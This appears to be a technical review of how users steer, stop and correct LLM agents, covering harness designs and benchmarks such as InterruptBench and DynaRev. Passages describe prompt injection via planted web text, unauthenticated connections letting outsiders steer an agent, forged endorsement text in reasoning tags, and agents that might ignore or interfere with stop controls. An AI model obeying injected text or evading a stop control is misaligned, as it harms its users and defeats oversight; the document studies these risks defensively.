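These pauses avoid the delays of steering, but they can handle a correction badly. The tool in LlamaIndex's example proceeds only if the answer is exactly "yes". If the organiser replies "Yes, but make it vegetarian", the tool cancels the task and reports only that it was aborted, so the model never receives the request for vegetarian food. Strands Agents accepts "y" or "yes" by default and cancels the call otherwise. Developers can change both checks, and LangGraph's options to edit or respond suit this kind of answer better.

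Strands Agents also has an optional trust setting. A user who answers "trust" approves the current call and all later calls to the same tool in that session. If the organiser trusts the payment tool when the agent pays for the hotel rooms, the agent won't ask her before using it to pay the caterer.

### Reaching agents that work for other agents

An agent can delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own context. Suppose the dinner agent has one sub-agent dealing with the caterer, one with the hotel and one with the guests. A message added to the main agent's context does not reach any of them.

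Delegation can also make the main agent hard to reach. In KISS Sorcar, the main agent starts sub-agents through a tool call that returns only once it has collected their results. With the simple loop above, a steering message would wait until the slowest sub-agent had finished. The organiser's correction could go unread while the first sub-agent ordered the beef and the third announced it to the guests.

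Sen reports that users can steer KISS Sorcar's parallel sub-agents with the same kind of message that steers the main agent. The harness delivers the message to the selected agent, so the message doesn't have to wait for the main agent's tool call to return. That seems like the right design, but Sen's benchmark results don't test it. They come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 programming tasks that agents complete without a user to steer them.

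In OpenAI's Codex, users can ask the main agent to steer or stop a running sub-agent, or use the `/agent` command to switch to the sub-agent's own thread. Users who go through the main agent don't have to know which sub-agent is doing what, but the main agent may leave something out when it passes the message on. A message typed directly into the sub-agent's thread keeps the user's wording, but the main agent may not know about it. For example, a user might tell a sub-agent directly not to order beef from a caterer. If the caterer later drops out and the main agent starts a new sub-agent to find another, the new one could order beef again.

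A harness could avoid both problems by recording the user's exact words in the main agent's context and copying them to every sub-agent they might affect, including any that start later. The organiser's message should go to the sub-agents handling the caterer and the guests. The sub-agent booking hotel rooms probably doesn't need it, and might change the breakfast order by mistake if it received it.

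An abort has to reach the sub-agents too. If it cancels only the main agent, the sub-agents can keep spending money on results nobody is waiting for.

### Showing that a message came from the user

A steering message ends up in the same context as every web page, email and file the agent has read. Suppose the caterer's website contains the sentence "The organiser has approved the premium menu." The model needs a way to tell that the organiser didn't write it.

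The harness provides this by labelling text according to how it arrived. In AgentScope, each message records the sender's name and role (user, assistant or system), and tool results have their own content type. Text that the organiser types into the input box enters as a user message, while text from the caterer's website enters as a tool result, whoever is named as its author. For this to work, the software must also prevent web pages from imitating the markers that separate messages.

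A model may not respect labels even when they are correct. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent is likely to read, hoping the model will follow them despite their label. By default, the Codex CLI searches a stored index of web pages rather than fetching live ones, which reduces the risk, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

The label is also only as reliable as the connection behind it. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the interface other programs use to control Codex, including a command that adds user input to a running turn. Its experimental WebSocket option currently accepts remote connections without authentication by default. Anyone who can reach an unprotected server could therefore steer the agent as if they were its user. OpenAI advises developers to set up authentication before exposing such a server to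 other machines.

Some of these checks don't reliably establish who sent a message. LlamaIndex's example waits for an answer from a user named "Laurie", but the program that sends the answer copies that name from the request, so an answer from anyone at the keyboard is accepted as Laurie's. LlamaIndex also mentions that a separate agent could supply the input, in which case the "human response" isn't from a human. One of KISS Sorcar's sample tasks checks a Slack channel and runs incoming messages as tasks, so everyone in the channel can give the agent orders unless the developer restricts who can post there.

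### Stopping an agent that might not comply

A typed "stop" is normally handled like any other steering message. It waits for a safe point, the model reads it, and the run ends only if the model then requests no more tools. The model will usually comply, but a person who wants to stop an agent may already have seen it ignore an instruction, and so has less reason to rely on it to follow this one.

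The harness can stop an agent without the model's compliance by cancelling the current model call or tool call and not starting another. The Copilot SDK does this with `session.abort()`. *Day 16* (Wang, 2026), a tutorial on the SDK, explains that the command adds no message to the conversation and leaves the session open for new instructions. Aborting doesn't reverse actions the agent has already completed.

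Products could better connect the two kinds of stop by having the harness abort at once when a user types only "stop", then ask what they want next. The harness would have to match the whole message, because "stop offering beef" is a correction and shouldn't end the run.

An enforced stop may leave background processes running. OpenAI's interface has one command that interrupts a turn and a separate, experimental one that stops background processes, so a developer building a stop button may need both.

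A harness that recovers from failures needs to distinguish a user's stop from a crash. When an error ends a stretch of work in KISS Sorcar, the harness summarises what the agent has done and starts a fresh session to continue. This helps after a crash, but a harness that treated a user's stop as a crash would restart the agent.

An agent may also be able to interfere with the harness. KISS Sorcar's instructions to the model include the ID number of the process it runs in and an order never to kill that process. This protection relies on the model to comply, so a stop control is more dependable if it runs somewhere the agent has no permission to change.

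Some systems will be legally required to let people stop them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, though one that books dinners probably wouldn't.

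These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start dates of the high-risk requirements. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

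A typed "stop" that the model can ignore would be a weak way to meet the requirement. Even an enforced stop may not be enough, because the Act requires the system to halt in a safe state. If someone stops a recruitment agent halfway through sending decisions, some applicants will have received a rejection that the employer may want to withdraw, and others will have heard nothing. The developer has to work out beforehand where the agent can safely stop and what it should leave for a person to finish.

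## Editing the plan, sharing the workspace and taking control

A steering message can reach the model promptly without specifying everything that needs to change. If a user writes "The menu must be vegetarian", the model has to work out for itself that this affects the caterer's order, the email to the guests and the reminder it plans to send next week.

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong for agents that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A user may see that the agent has opened the wrong dropdown menu but struggle to describe the right one when several look alike. Users also tend to say what they now want without saying what the agent should keep, so the agent may regenerate the whole workflow and lose finished work.

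Editing a written plan removes some of the guesswork. If the plan says "Order beef for all guests" and the organiser changes "beef" to "a vegetarian main course", nobody has to infer which step she means. She might overlook the reminder further down in the plan, but she has a list to check.

### Planning and interrupting in Magentic-UI

Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype gives users this kind of plan. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files.

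1. The Orchestrator reads the request, asks a question if it is unclear, and drafts a plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it.
2. The user edits the steps, asks for changes in chat or requests a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts.
3. During the run, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense, then instructs the next agent. If it wants a new plan, it needs the user's approval.
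4. The user can pause at any time to clarify something, change upcoming steps or take over the browser, which the agent gives up at once.
5. The user sends a follow-up message and the agents resume.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. With GPT-4o and no user, the system answered 30.3% correctly. A simulated user running on a stronger model raised this to 42.6%, and one that had a human-written solution plan for each question raised it to 51.9%. The system asked the first user for help in only 4.3% of tasks and the second in only 10%.

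It is unclear how much of the gain came from collaboration. The simulated users commented on plans, answered questions and supplied a final answer if the system produced none, but they never interrupted or took over. The user with the solution plans, which often contained the answer, supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Those tasks alone could account for most of the 21.6-point gain. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in whenever they like, but real users also rarely have a worked solution to consult.

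The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They gave the system an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only 41.7% said they would like to use it frequently.

Seven of the 12 participants edited plans before the run, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed something during the run. Four said that the system followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't taken in their changes. One of those three said, "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four participants wanted to change a step that the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there, but the plan editor didn't let them.

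### Rerunning only what depends on the change

A plan lists steps in order, but a later step doesn't necessarily depend on an earlier one. The agent may book the hotel after the caterer, yet changing the menu doesn't affect the rooms. To rerun only the steps affected by an edit, a system needs a record of which steps depend on which.

CohortFlow keeps such a record for groups of patients. In one example, a clinician asks for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension, and the system stores these as two conditions, p₁ and p₂, joined by "or". The clinician then adds that patients must be under 40. A language model translates this message into a small change to the stored definition, which adds a third condition and leaves the first two alone:

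$$(p_1 \lor p_2) \land p_3$$

The system then compares the new definition with the work it has already done. It reuses a result if the operation that produced it hasn't changed, the result is still available, and all its inputs can be reused too. Otherwise it reruns that part. For example, when the researchers widened a permitted gap between two medical events from 7 to 14 days, CohortFlow kept its searches for the events and redid only the date comparison and the steps after it.

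*CohortFlow* reports a test of the first stage, updating the definition, on 126 corrections across 100 scenarios. The comparison system used the same small model but regenerated the whole definition each time. The two systems were about equally accurate, with F1 scores of 77.0% and 76.4% for the individual requirements. Local changes took an average of 38.8 seconds when the correction arrived mid-run, compared with 69.7 for regeneration, and 17.1 seconds compared with 48.6 when it arrived afterwards. They also needed 38.1% fewer model calls but used 16.5% more tokens in total, because each call included more context.

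Local changes may make it harder to fit the requirements together. In the 35 cases the researchers could compare, the logic of the definition was correct 85.7% of the time with local changes and 94.3% with full regeneration. That difference could be due to chance, but such errors matter because they can make the whole definition wrong even when each requirement is right. For example, if the system attached the age limit only to hypertension, it would include diabetics of every age.

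CohortFlow also handled ambiguous corrections poorly. The researchers wrote eight that called for a clarifying question. CohortFlow asked one in only one case, while the system that started over did so in four. Storing a definition doesn't make the clinician's sentence any clearer, and if the system misreads it, the mistake becomes part of the definition that later steps use. The clinician can find the mistake only by checking the definition.

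The researchers tested the second stage, which reuses earlier results, on only three corrections. It worked in all three, so the idea can work, but the test doesn't show how much time it saves in practice.

Plover divides its plan into completed and pending steps, and a correction can change only the pending ones. Users can edit the steps, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot to mark the right button. Plover then shows the revised plan next to the old one and waits for approval. All six people who tried an early version found drawing more precise than words for pointing at things on the screen.

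This division protects finished work, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a completed step by editing it. If the agent has already emailed the beef menu, someone has to add a new step to send a correction.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested their agent on 38 computer tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed in published results. The agent completed 12 without help. The first author then helped with the other 26, stepping in about twice per task, and the agent completed 17 and partly completed another six. The researchers present this as an upper bound, since few users know the system as well as its designer. Some of the improvement may also be luck. Since 12 tasks succeeded on a fresh attempt, a few more might have succeeded on another attempt without help.

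*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) applies the idea to group decisions, with several agents acting as specialists in fields such as finance and law. The system stores their evidence, assumptions and conclusions as a graph, and turns each human intervention into a change to that graph. In one example, a company cuts the budget for a product launch from 100 million to 40 million. This rules out a strategy of paying to acquire customers but doesn't affect the legal conclusions, so the system doesn't need to redo the legal analysis.

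On 600 computer-generated graphs, the method found exactly the conclusions that each change affected while inspecting 14.59% of the nodes. But those graphs recorded every dependency. When Manivannan deleted a random 10% of the links, the method found all the affected conclusions in only 60% of cases. An agent that writes its own record of dependencies will presumably miss some too.

Even a perfect record may not be enough. In a test with 12 invented business decisions, the version that redid only the affected parts reached a valid decision in six cases and abstained in the other six. The versions that didn't limit the work this way reached one in all 12. The agent abstained because it hadn't received enough of the information that stayed the same. For example, an agent choosing a new caterer still needs to know the budget, even though the budget hasn't changed.

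### Working at the same time

Some users prefer to do part of the work themselves while the agent continues, rather than describe the change or edit a plan. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this with professional designers in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps on a shared canvas.

Ten designers tried a first version of the agent, which drew each element on the canvas where they could watch. Seeing the work take shape made them want to join in. But the agent couldn't tell their changes from its own, and sometimes misread or reversed them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while it worked.

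The researchers then built CLEO, which tracks who changed what and updates its plan only if the user's actions conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO to complete a section of a portfolio site and to design a startup's webpage from scratch. Within two days of the study's start, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained why they acted as they did.

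The 12 sessions produced 255 turns. The designers worked alongside the agent in 33.73% of them, gave it spoken directions in 26.67% and stopped it in 7.06%. They watched it in about 70% of turns, and in a similar share they left it alone for at least part of the time. The categories overlap because a designer could do several things in one turn.

The response they wanted depended on what they were doing.

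| What the designer does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Edits something the agent is working on | Adopt the edit |
| Changes one element as an example | Adopt the edit and apply it to similar elements |
| Finishes a part the agent hasn't reached | Leave that part alone and drop it from the plan |
| Copies unfinished work to develop separately | Carry on with the original and leave the copy alone |

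The first two rows can look identical, because a designer who makes one button blue may want only that button changed or every button on the page. An edit identifies its target more precisely than a message does, but it can be less clear how far the change should extend. Son and colleagues suggest that agents use context to judge this, though their study didn't measure how often CLEO judged correctly.

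Designers tended to edit directly when they had no other work to do and found showing easier than explaining. When they were busy with their own work, they more often spoke to the agent. Besides fixing mistakes, they stepped in for reasons that would remain even if the agent were more accurate. Some saw an idea worth developing in its unfinished work, and others wanted to settle the fine details themselves.

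### Taking over and handing back

In a takeover, the agent stops while the person works, so the two can't edit the same thing at once, but difficulty arises when the agent resumes.

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the browser extension behind the CowCorpus dataset passes control between the agent and the user. The agent highlights its next action on the page, explains it and waits up to five seconds, then goes ahead unless the user objects. If the user pauses the agent, the extension starts recording what they click and type. A language model removes irrelevant actions and translates the rest into the format the agent uses for its own actions. When the user presses resume, the agent chooses its next step using the full history, including the steps the user took.

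Three of the researchers tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks. With GPT-4o, the agent succeeded in 48% of tasks alone and 95% with their help, which took an average of 1.1 human steps per task. Working without the agent, the researchers succeeded in 89% and took an average of 9.9 steps. The six-point gap between 95% and 89% amounts to only one or two tasks.

Llama 8B, a much weaker model, had a larger gain, with its success rate rising from 4% alone to 81% with help. But the person took nearly half the steps and almost always had to finish the task, and the researchers had a higher success rate working alone. Handing control back is useful only if the agent can then make progress on the task.

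Suppose the organiser takes over the caterer's website, changes the order to vegetarian and presses resume. If the agent continues from what it saw before the takeover, it may submit the old order again and overwrite hers. It therefore has to reread the page before continuing. Even then, its plan still calls for beef, so it may treat the vegetarian order as a mistake and change it back.

The first agent in the Figma study had this problem. It compared the canvas before and after each round of work but couldn't tell which changes came from the designer. An agent needs to know both the current state and who produced it. CowPilot's log shows who took each action in the browser, but it can't record a phone call to the caterer, so the organiser would have to tell the agent about that herself.

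The plan needs updating as well. In Plover, steps that a person does by hand change the screen but aren't yet added to the plan. If the organiser pays the deposit during a takeover, this kind of plan would still list the payment as pending, and the agent might pay twice. A harness could reduce the risk by checking, just before each important action, that the relevant details still match what the agent last read. If they don't, the agent should work out why or ask before it acts.

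### The effort of reading a plan

Reviewing plans takes effort. Five of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after asking for the change. Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that for short or routine tasks, inspecting and revising a plan may take more effort than it saves.

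Plans can also be hard to judge even when they are easy to read. Venkatesan and colleagues had Plover write plans for 25 tasks reconstructed from recordings of a program that explored software automatically. The plans scored 0.97 out of 1 for having steps an agent could carry out, but only 0.62 for covering the phases of the recorded task and 0.41 for putting them in the right order. Some differences may be harmless, because the recordings didn't show a person at work. Still, a user who checks each line for errors could approve such a plan without noticing what is missing.

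### Whether agents follow an edited plan

Editing a plan helps only if the agent then follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026), the closest large study of this, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, using four models and eight variations of the plan. Giving the agent a standard plan helped it fix more software problems, and reminding it of the plan periodically reduced violations. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so a user who edits a plan badly may be worse off if the agent follows it.

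Those plans came with the agent's instructions. A search found no measurements of the same kind for plans that users edit during a run, so the best direct evidence is still the mixed reports from Magentic-UI's 12 participants.

Existing scoring methods would need changes to fill the gap. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent completed each part of its plan. If the agent explicitly revises the plan, the judge uses the revised version. But extra actions don't lower the score unless they replace or prevent a planned step. If the organiser deleted "Send the beef menu to all guests" and the agent sent it anyway, it could still get full marks by completing the remaining steps. A test of edited plans would have to check that the agent leaves out what the user removed.

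## How well models adapt when the instructions change

A model can receive a clear correction in time and still fail to change what it does next. To measure how often this happens, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer after the instructions change. Many researchers take a problem from an existing benchmark, give the model an altered version, and later send a correction that restores the original. The benchmark's own grader can then mark the result.

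Results depend on whether the correction arrives while the model is reasoning, between an agent's actions, or after it has handed in its work. They also depend on what the researchers compare the corrected run with, and some of the best-known figures come from a comparison that can't show how much worse a model does when the correction comes late.

### Changes that arrive during reasoning

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, which can take more than six minutes on hard programming problems. A harness that delivers messages only between model calls can't reach the model during that time. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a message arrives while the model is still reasoning.

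The researchers first let a model solve a problem without interruption and recorded how long its reasoning was. Then they cut the reasoning off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, inserted text and let the model continue. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 AIME (a hard American mathematics contest) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The researchers used these models, which all have published weights, because companies that sell access to closed models don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning.

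| Interruption | What it asks for | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | An answer now, with no more reasoning | Reasoning leakage: the model goes on reasoning inside its answer |
| Speed-up | An answer as soon as possible | Panic: the model drops its reasoning and answers wrongly |
| Update | A solution to the corrected problem | Self-doubt: the model questions the correction and fails to use it |

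After a hard stop, accuracy was generally higher the more reasoning the model had done. But early stops on hard problems sometimes produced answers ten times as long as usual. In one programming task, the model had to decide whether closing each road in a network would lengthen the shortest route. Once its reasoning was over, it began writing the program but kept working through the problem in dozens of lines of comments, including "So I'm stuck again." A user who stops a model to get a quick answer may therefore still have to wait.

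Requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems but cut accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones. Wu and colleagues counted a response as panic if the model ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining space. GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 30% of AIME runs when the request came at the 30% mark, and in under 5% when it came at the 90% mark.

One of the AIME problems asks for the chance that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. Before it was asked to hurry, the model had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that only one of those wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. After the request, it set up the right fraction but wrongly simplified it to 1/105 in the last line.

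Updates are the closest of the three to an ordinary correction. In one problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and the update changes the range to 1 to y. The model quoted the update, pointed out that it contradicted the initial statement, and went back and forth between the two. When updates came late, accuracy fell by up to 60%. The comparison is fair because the corrected problem is the original benchmark problem, which the models could also attempt from the start.

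When updates arrived at the 30% mark, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 88% of the 50 cases they checked by hand. GPT-OSS showed little self-doubt, but the other models showed it even though their instructions had told them to expect updates.

The researchers fixed much of this by adding a few sentences to the prompt after the update, written in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. With the addition, a model usually needed fewer tokens in total than if it had started again.

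Some of the original loss probably occurred because the update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, with only a pair of tags to show that the user had sent it. When Wu and colleagues ended the model's reasoning and sent the update as an ordinary user message, the models did better than with the bare tags, though slightly worse than with the added sentences. Harnesses deliver steering messages as user messages, so the 60% figure probably overstates what users of current products would see.

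The added sentences also describe a check that the model never made. A harness could safely insert them after a message it has confirmed came from the user. If it inserted them after any text in the right tags, an attacker could plant text in those tags and get the same endorsement.

Some doubt is also useful, because a model that never questioned inserted lines would accept false ones too. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports experiments that altered a model's reasoning but not the problem. Expressions of doubt rose right after most kinds of alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. They were slightly more common in runs that ended with the right answer.

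No later work seems to have fixed this problem through training. Wu and colleagues propose training on simulated interruptions, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for the three failures. Asking for shorter reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When they told Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to brief notes and then asked it to hurry on AIME problems, it panicked in 13.1% of runs, compared with 3.8% when it reasoned normally. A bigger model doesn't necessarily help either, since GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than GPT-OSS-20B (52.8% against 30.7%).

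### Corrections during a web task

An agent whose instructions change must revise its reasoning and also deal with the clicks, typing and page changes it has already made. InterruptBench, a benchmark by Zou and colleagues, tests this with 165 tasks on working copies of five sites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, the shop's management system and a map.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three altered requests, each with a message that restores the original request. One message is an addition, one a revision and one a retraction. The test then has three steps.

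1. The agent carries out the altered request without interruption, and the researchers count its actions.
2. They replay the first 60% of those actions.
3. They insert the message, and the agent continues from there.

To see how quickly agents recover, Zou and colleagues calculate the share of tasks solved within k actions of the message:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\tau_i \le k]$$

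N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes between the message and success on task i. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the agent succeeds within k actions and 0 otherwise. If an agent solves 83 of the 165 tasks within ten actions of the message, SR(10) is about 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached roughly that level after additions, and 55% by 30 actions. All the models' curves rose quickly for about ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that hadn't recovered by then rarely recovered later.

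The table shows the share of tasks each model eventually solved with the message, and in parentheses the share it solved without it. The percentages follow from the paper's counts of successes and failures. (Two captions in its appendices swap the labels for these counts, but the success curves show which reading is right.)

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
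| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Each model did about equally well with all three kinds of message, but the retraction figures overstate how well the models adapted. Every message was supposed to change the right answer, yet Opus solved 30% of the retraction tasks without receiving the retraction. Of the 85 retraction tasks it solved with the message, it also solved 44 without it. Either some of the retractions weren't necessary, or the agent ignored the extra requirement from the start.

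Additions barely changed the number of actions the models took. The average difference ranged from about one fewer per task (Opus) to 0.8 more (Sonnet). The additions did make the models write more, and Haiku produced an extra 1,699 tokens per task. Most of that extra text came from tasks that Haiku failed with or without the message.

On the tasks that Haiku failed without the message but solved with it, the message led it to use 2.31 fewer actions and only 331 more tokens. The paper's discussion reports 6.67 extra actions and 1,808 extra tokens for these tasks, but its table lists those figures for three tasks that Haiku solved without the message and failed with it. So the claim that weaker models have to work much harder to recover doesn't hold for Haiku.

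### Several corrections in one run

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues altered each request in three ways and sent up to three messages to correct it. The messages mixed additions, revisions and retractions.

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
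| Qwen3-235B | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

The rising numbers mostly reflect how much information the agent has received, because after one or two of the three messages it is still working from a wrong or incomplete request. They are not evidence that agents get better at handling interruptions with practice.

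DeepSeek is the exception, falling from 21.2% to 20.6% at the third message, a difference of one task. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. That may well happen, but a one-task difference is weak evidence for it.

The last column can be compared with the previous table, because both sets of runs end with the same 165 complete requests. Opus solved 52% to 55% of the tasks when a single message completed the request, but 42% when it took three. DeepSeek and Mistral also did worse with three messages, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well either way. Splitting a correction into several messages therefore seems to hurt some models and not others. The comparison is rough, because the requests that needed three corrections also started further from the complete version.

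### A route from the wrong place

In one of the map tasks, the agent reads a correction and still gives the wrong answer. The user asks how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compare. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum elsewhere in the city.

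In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the new starting point, but it leaves the old one in the "From" field. The page therefore still shows the route from downtown, and the agent reports the difference between those two times. In the successful run, the agent replaces the starting point and has the site recalculate the routes before comparing them.

The failed answer would be hard for the user to catch because it comes from a real calculation on a real map, and the agent seems to have understood. The user would have to check the "From" field or know roughly how long the trip takes.

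Zou and colleagues describe their interruptions as leaving earlier progress valid, but this one made a finished route useless, much as the vegetarian message did to the caterer's order. The repair was easy because the agent only had to edit one field. The next section covers commitments that are harder to reverse.

Voice assistants make the same kind of mistake. *EchoChain* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants that users can interrupt, calls it contextual inertia. In its example, a user interrupts to say they are limiting caffeine, and the assistant acknowledges this but recommends a caffeinated drink. The benchmark also tests for the opposite failure, in which the assistant forgets earlier requirements after an interruption. A test that checked only the newest instruction would miss this second failure. A later section covers why models acknowledge corrections without following them.

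### The comparison that is missing

InterruptBench compares agents that receive the correction with agents that never do. Opus solved 55% of the addition tasks with the correction and 13% without it, so the correction was useful and Opus often used it. This comparison doesn't show what Opus lost by receiving the information late.

To measure the effect of the late message, the researchers would have to give the agent the complete request at the start. If Opus solved 55% of the tasks that way too, the late message would have had no effect on its success rate, and its failures would come from the difficulty of the websites. If it solved 75%, the late message would have lowered its success rate by 20 points. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this comparison, so InterruptBench can't support the claim that interruptions are the reason these tasks are hard.

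The evidence on timing is also weak. Zou and colleagues report that Opus does better when messages come later, whereas smaller and open-weight models do worse because they find it harder to correct what they have already done. This is plausible, but the table behind it appears to contain copying errors. Haiku's results are identical to DeepSeek's on every site for messages at 40%, 60% and 80%, and Qwen's are identical to Mistral's at 80%. Haiku also scores about 28% overall for messages at 60%, compared with 37% or 38% for every kind of message in the main experiments.

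Even with correct figures, agents can be at very different stages of a task at "60% of the run". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, measured when agents reached comparable stages, such as seeing the first search results. On average they got there 57% of the way through, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points. On nearly half the tasks, the earliest and latest agents were more than 40 points apart. A message sent at 60% could therefore reach one agent before it had found any flights and another as it was choosing a seat.

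### Results from newer models

InterruptBench's six models date from 2025. *DynaRev* covers more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and provides the missing comparison, at least for additions.

Its 181 tasks involve finding things on the web, such as a flight that meets certain conditions. A language model monitors the run and sends each change to the instructions when the agent reaches a stage that any successful run must pass through. Some changes add a requirement, some replace one, and some apply only under a condition that the agent has to check, such as "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable."

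For 30 of the tasks with additions, the researchers also gave the agents all the requirements at the start. The last two columns show how the average share of requirements met changed when the agents received them gradually instead. These tasks come from two older benchmarks, of which Mind2Web 2 has the longer and more complicated tasks.

| Model | Requirements met, all tasks | Tasks fully completed | Gradual minus upfront, Online-Mind2Web | Gradual minus upfront, Mind2Web 2 |
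|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | −13.3 points | +10.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | −10.7 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | +16.1 | +11.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | +7.9 | +12.2 |

The ten differences average about one point in favour of gradual requirements, so late additions did not generally lower the quality of the work, but they did add about six steps per task on average. Each difference is based on only 15 tasks, too few to conclude that Claude does worse with late additions or that Qwen does better. Splitting up a request can plausibly help an agent by leading it through a complicated task in stages, or hurt it by making it repeat work until it runs out of steps.

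*DynaRev* also reports that an appropriate first response to a change only slightly improved the outcome. A judge examined what agents did just after each change and found the response appropriate about two-thirds of the time, with hardly any difference between models. Claude Opus 5.5 went on to meet 67.7% of the changed requirements when its first response was appropriate and 62.8% when it wasn't. In one run, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable and then chose a more expensive one. Someone who sees an agent change course in the first few steps after a correction can't assume that the correction will last.

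DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the judge and also has the highest share of completed tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about these scores. The benchmark also counts a requirement as unmet if the agent finishes before the requirement arrives, so a low score doesn't always mean the agent ignored a message.

### When old instructions have to be dropped

Earlier instructions still apply when a new one is added, but if an instruction is replaced or withdrawn, the model has to stop following it even though it is still in the context. Performance falls more in tests that include replacements or withdrawals.

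*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) compared models' performance on complete requests with their performance in conversations where the user made six changes. Two changes supplied missing details, two corrected earlier details and two switched to a related task. By the end, the user wanted the same thing as in the complete request. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of school mathematics problems when it received the complete request and 80.5% after the six changes. On database queries, its accuracy fell from 80% to 71%.

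They ran the same comparison on 50 software repairs, with each change arriving after the agent had submitted its work. Pushback like this is common in real coding sessions. GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one task.

GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to zero, but that probably reflects the limit on tool calls more than their understanding of the changes. GPT-5.1 was among the agents that used up the 100 calls allowed per turn, mostly on looking through files. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't fall at all, but the researchers had given it 200 calls because it often reached the lower limit.

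*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines outdated instructions and is a different study from Zou and colleagues', despite the title. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns a task into a conversation in which the user replaces some values and withdraws some requirements. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change the grade. The eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the 125 test tasks when they received the final request directly, and 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell from 59% to 18%.

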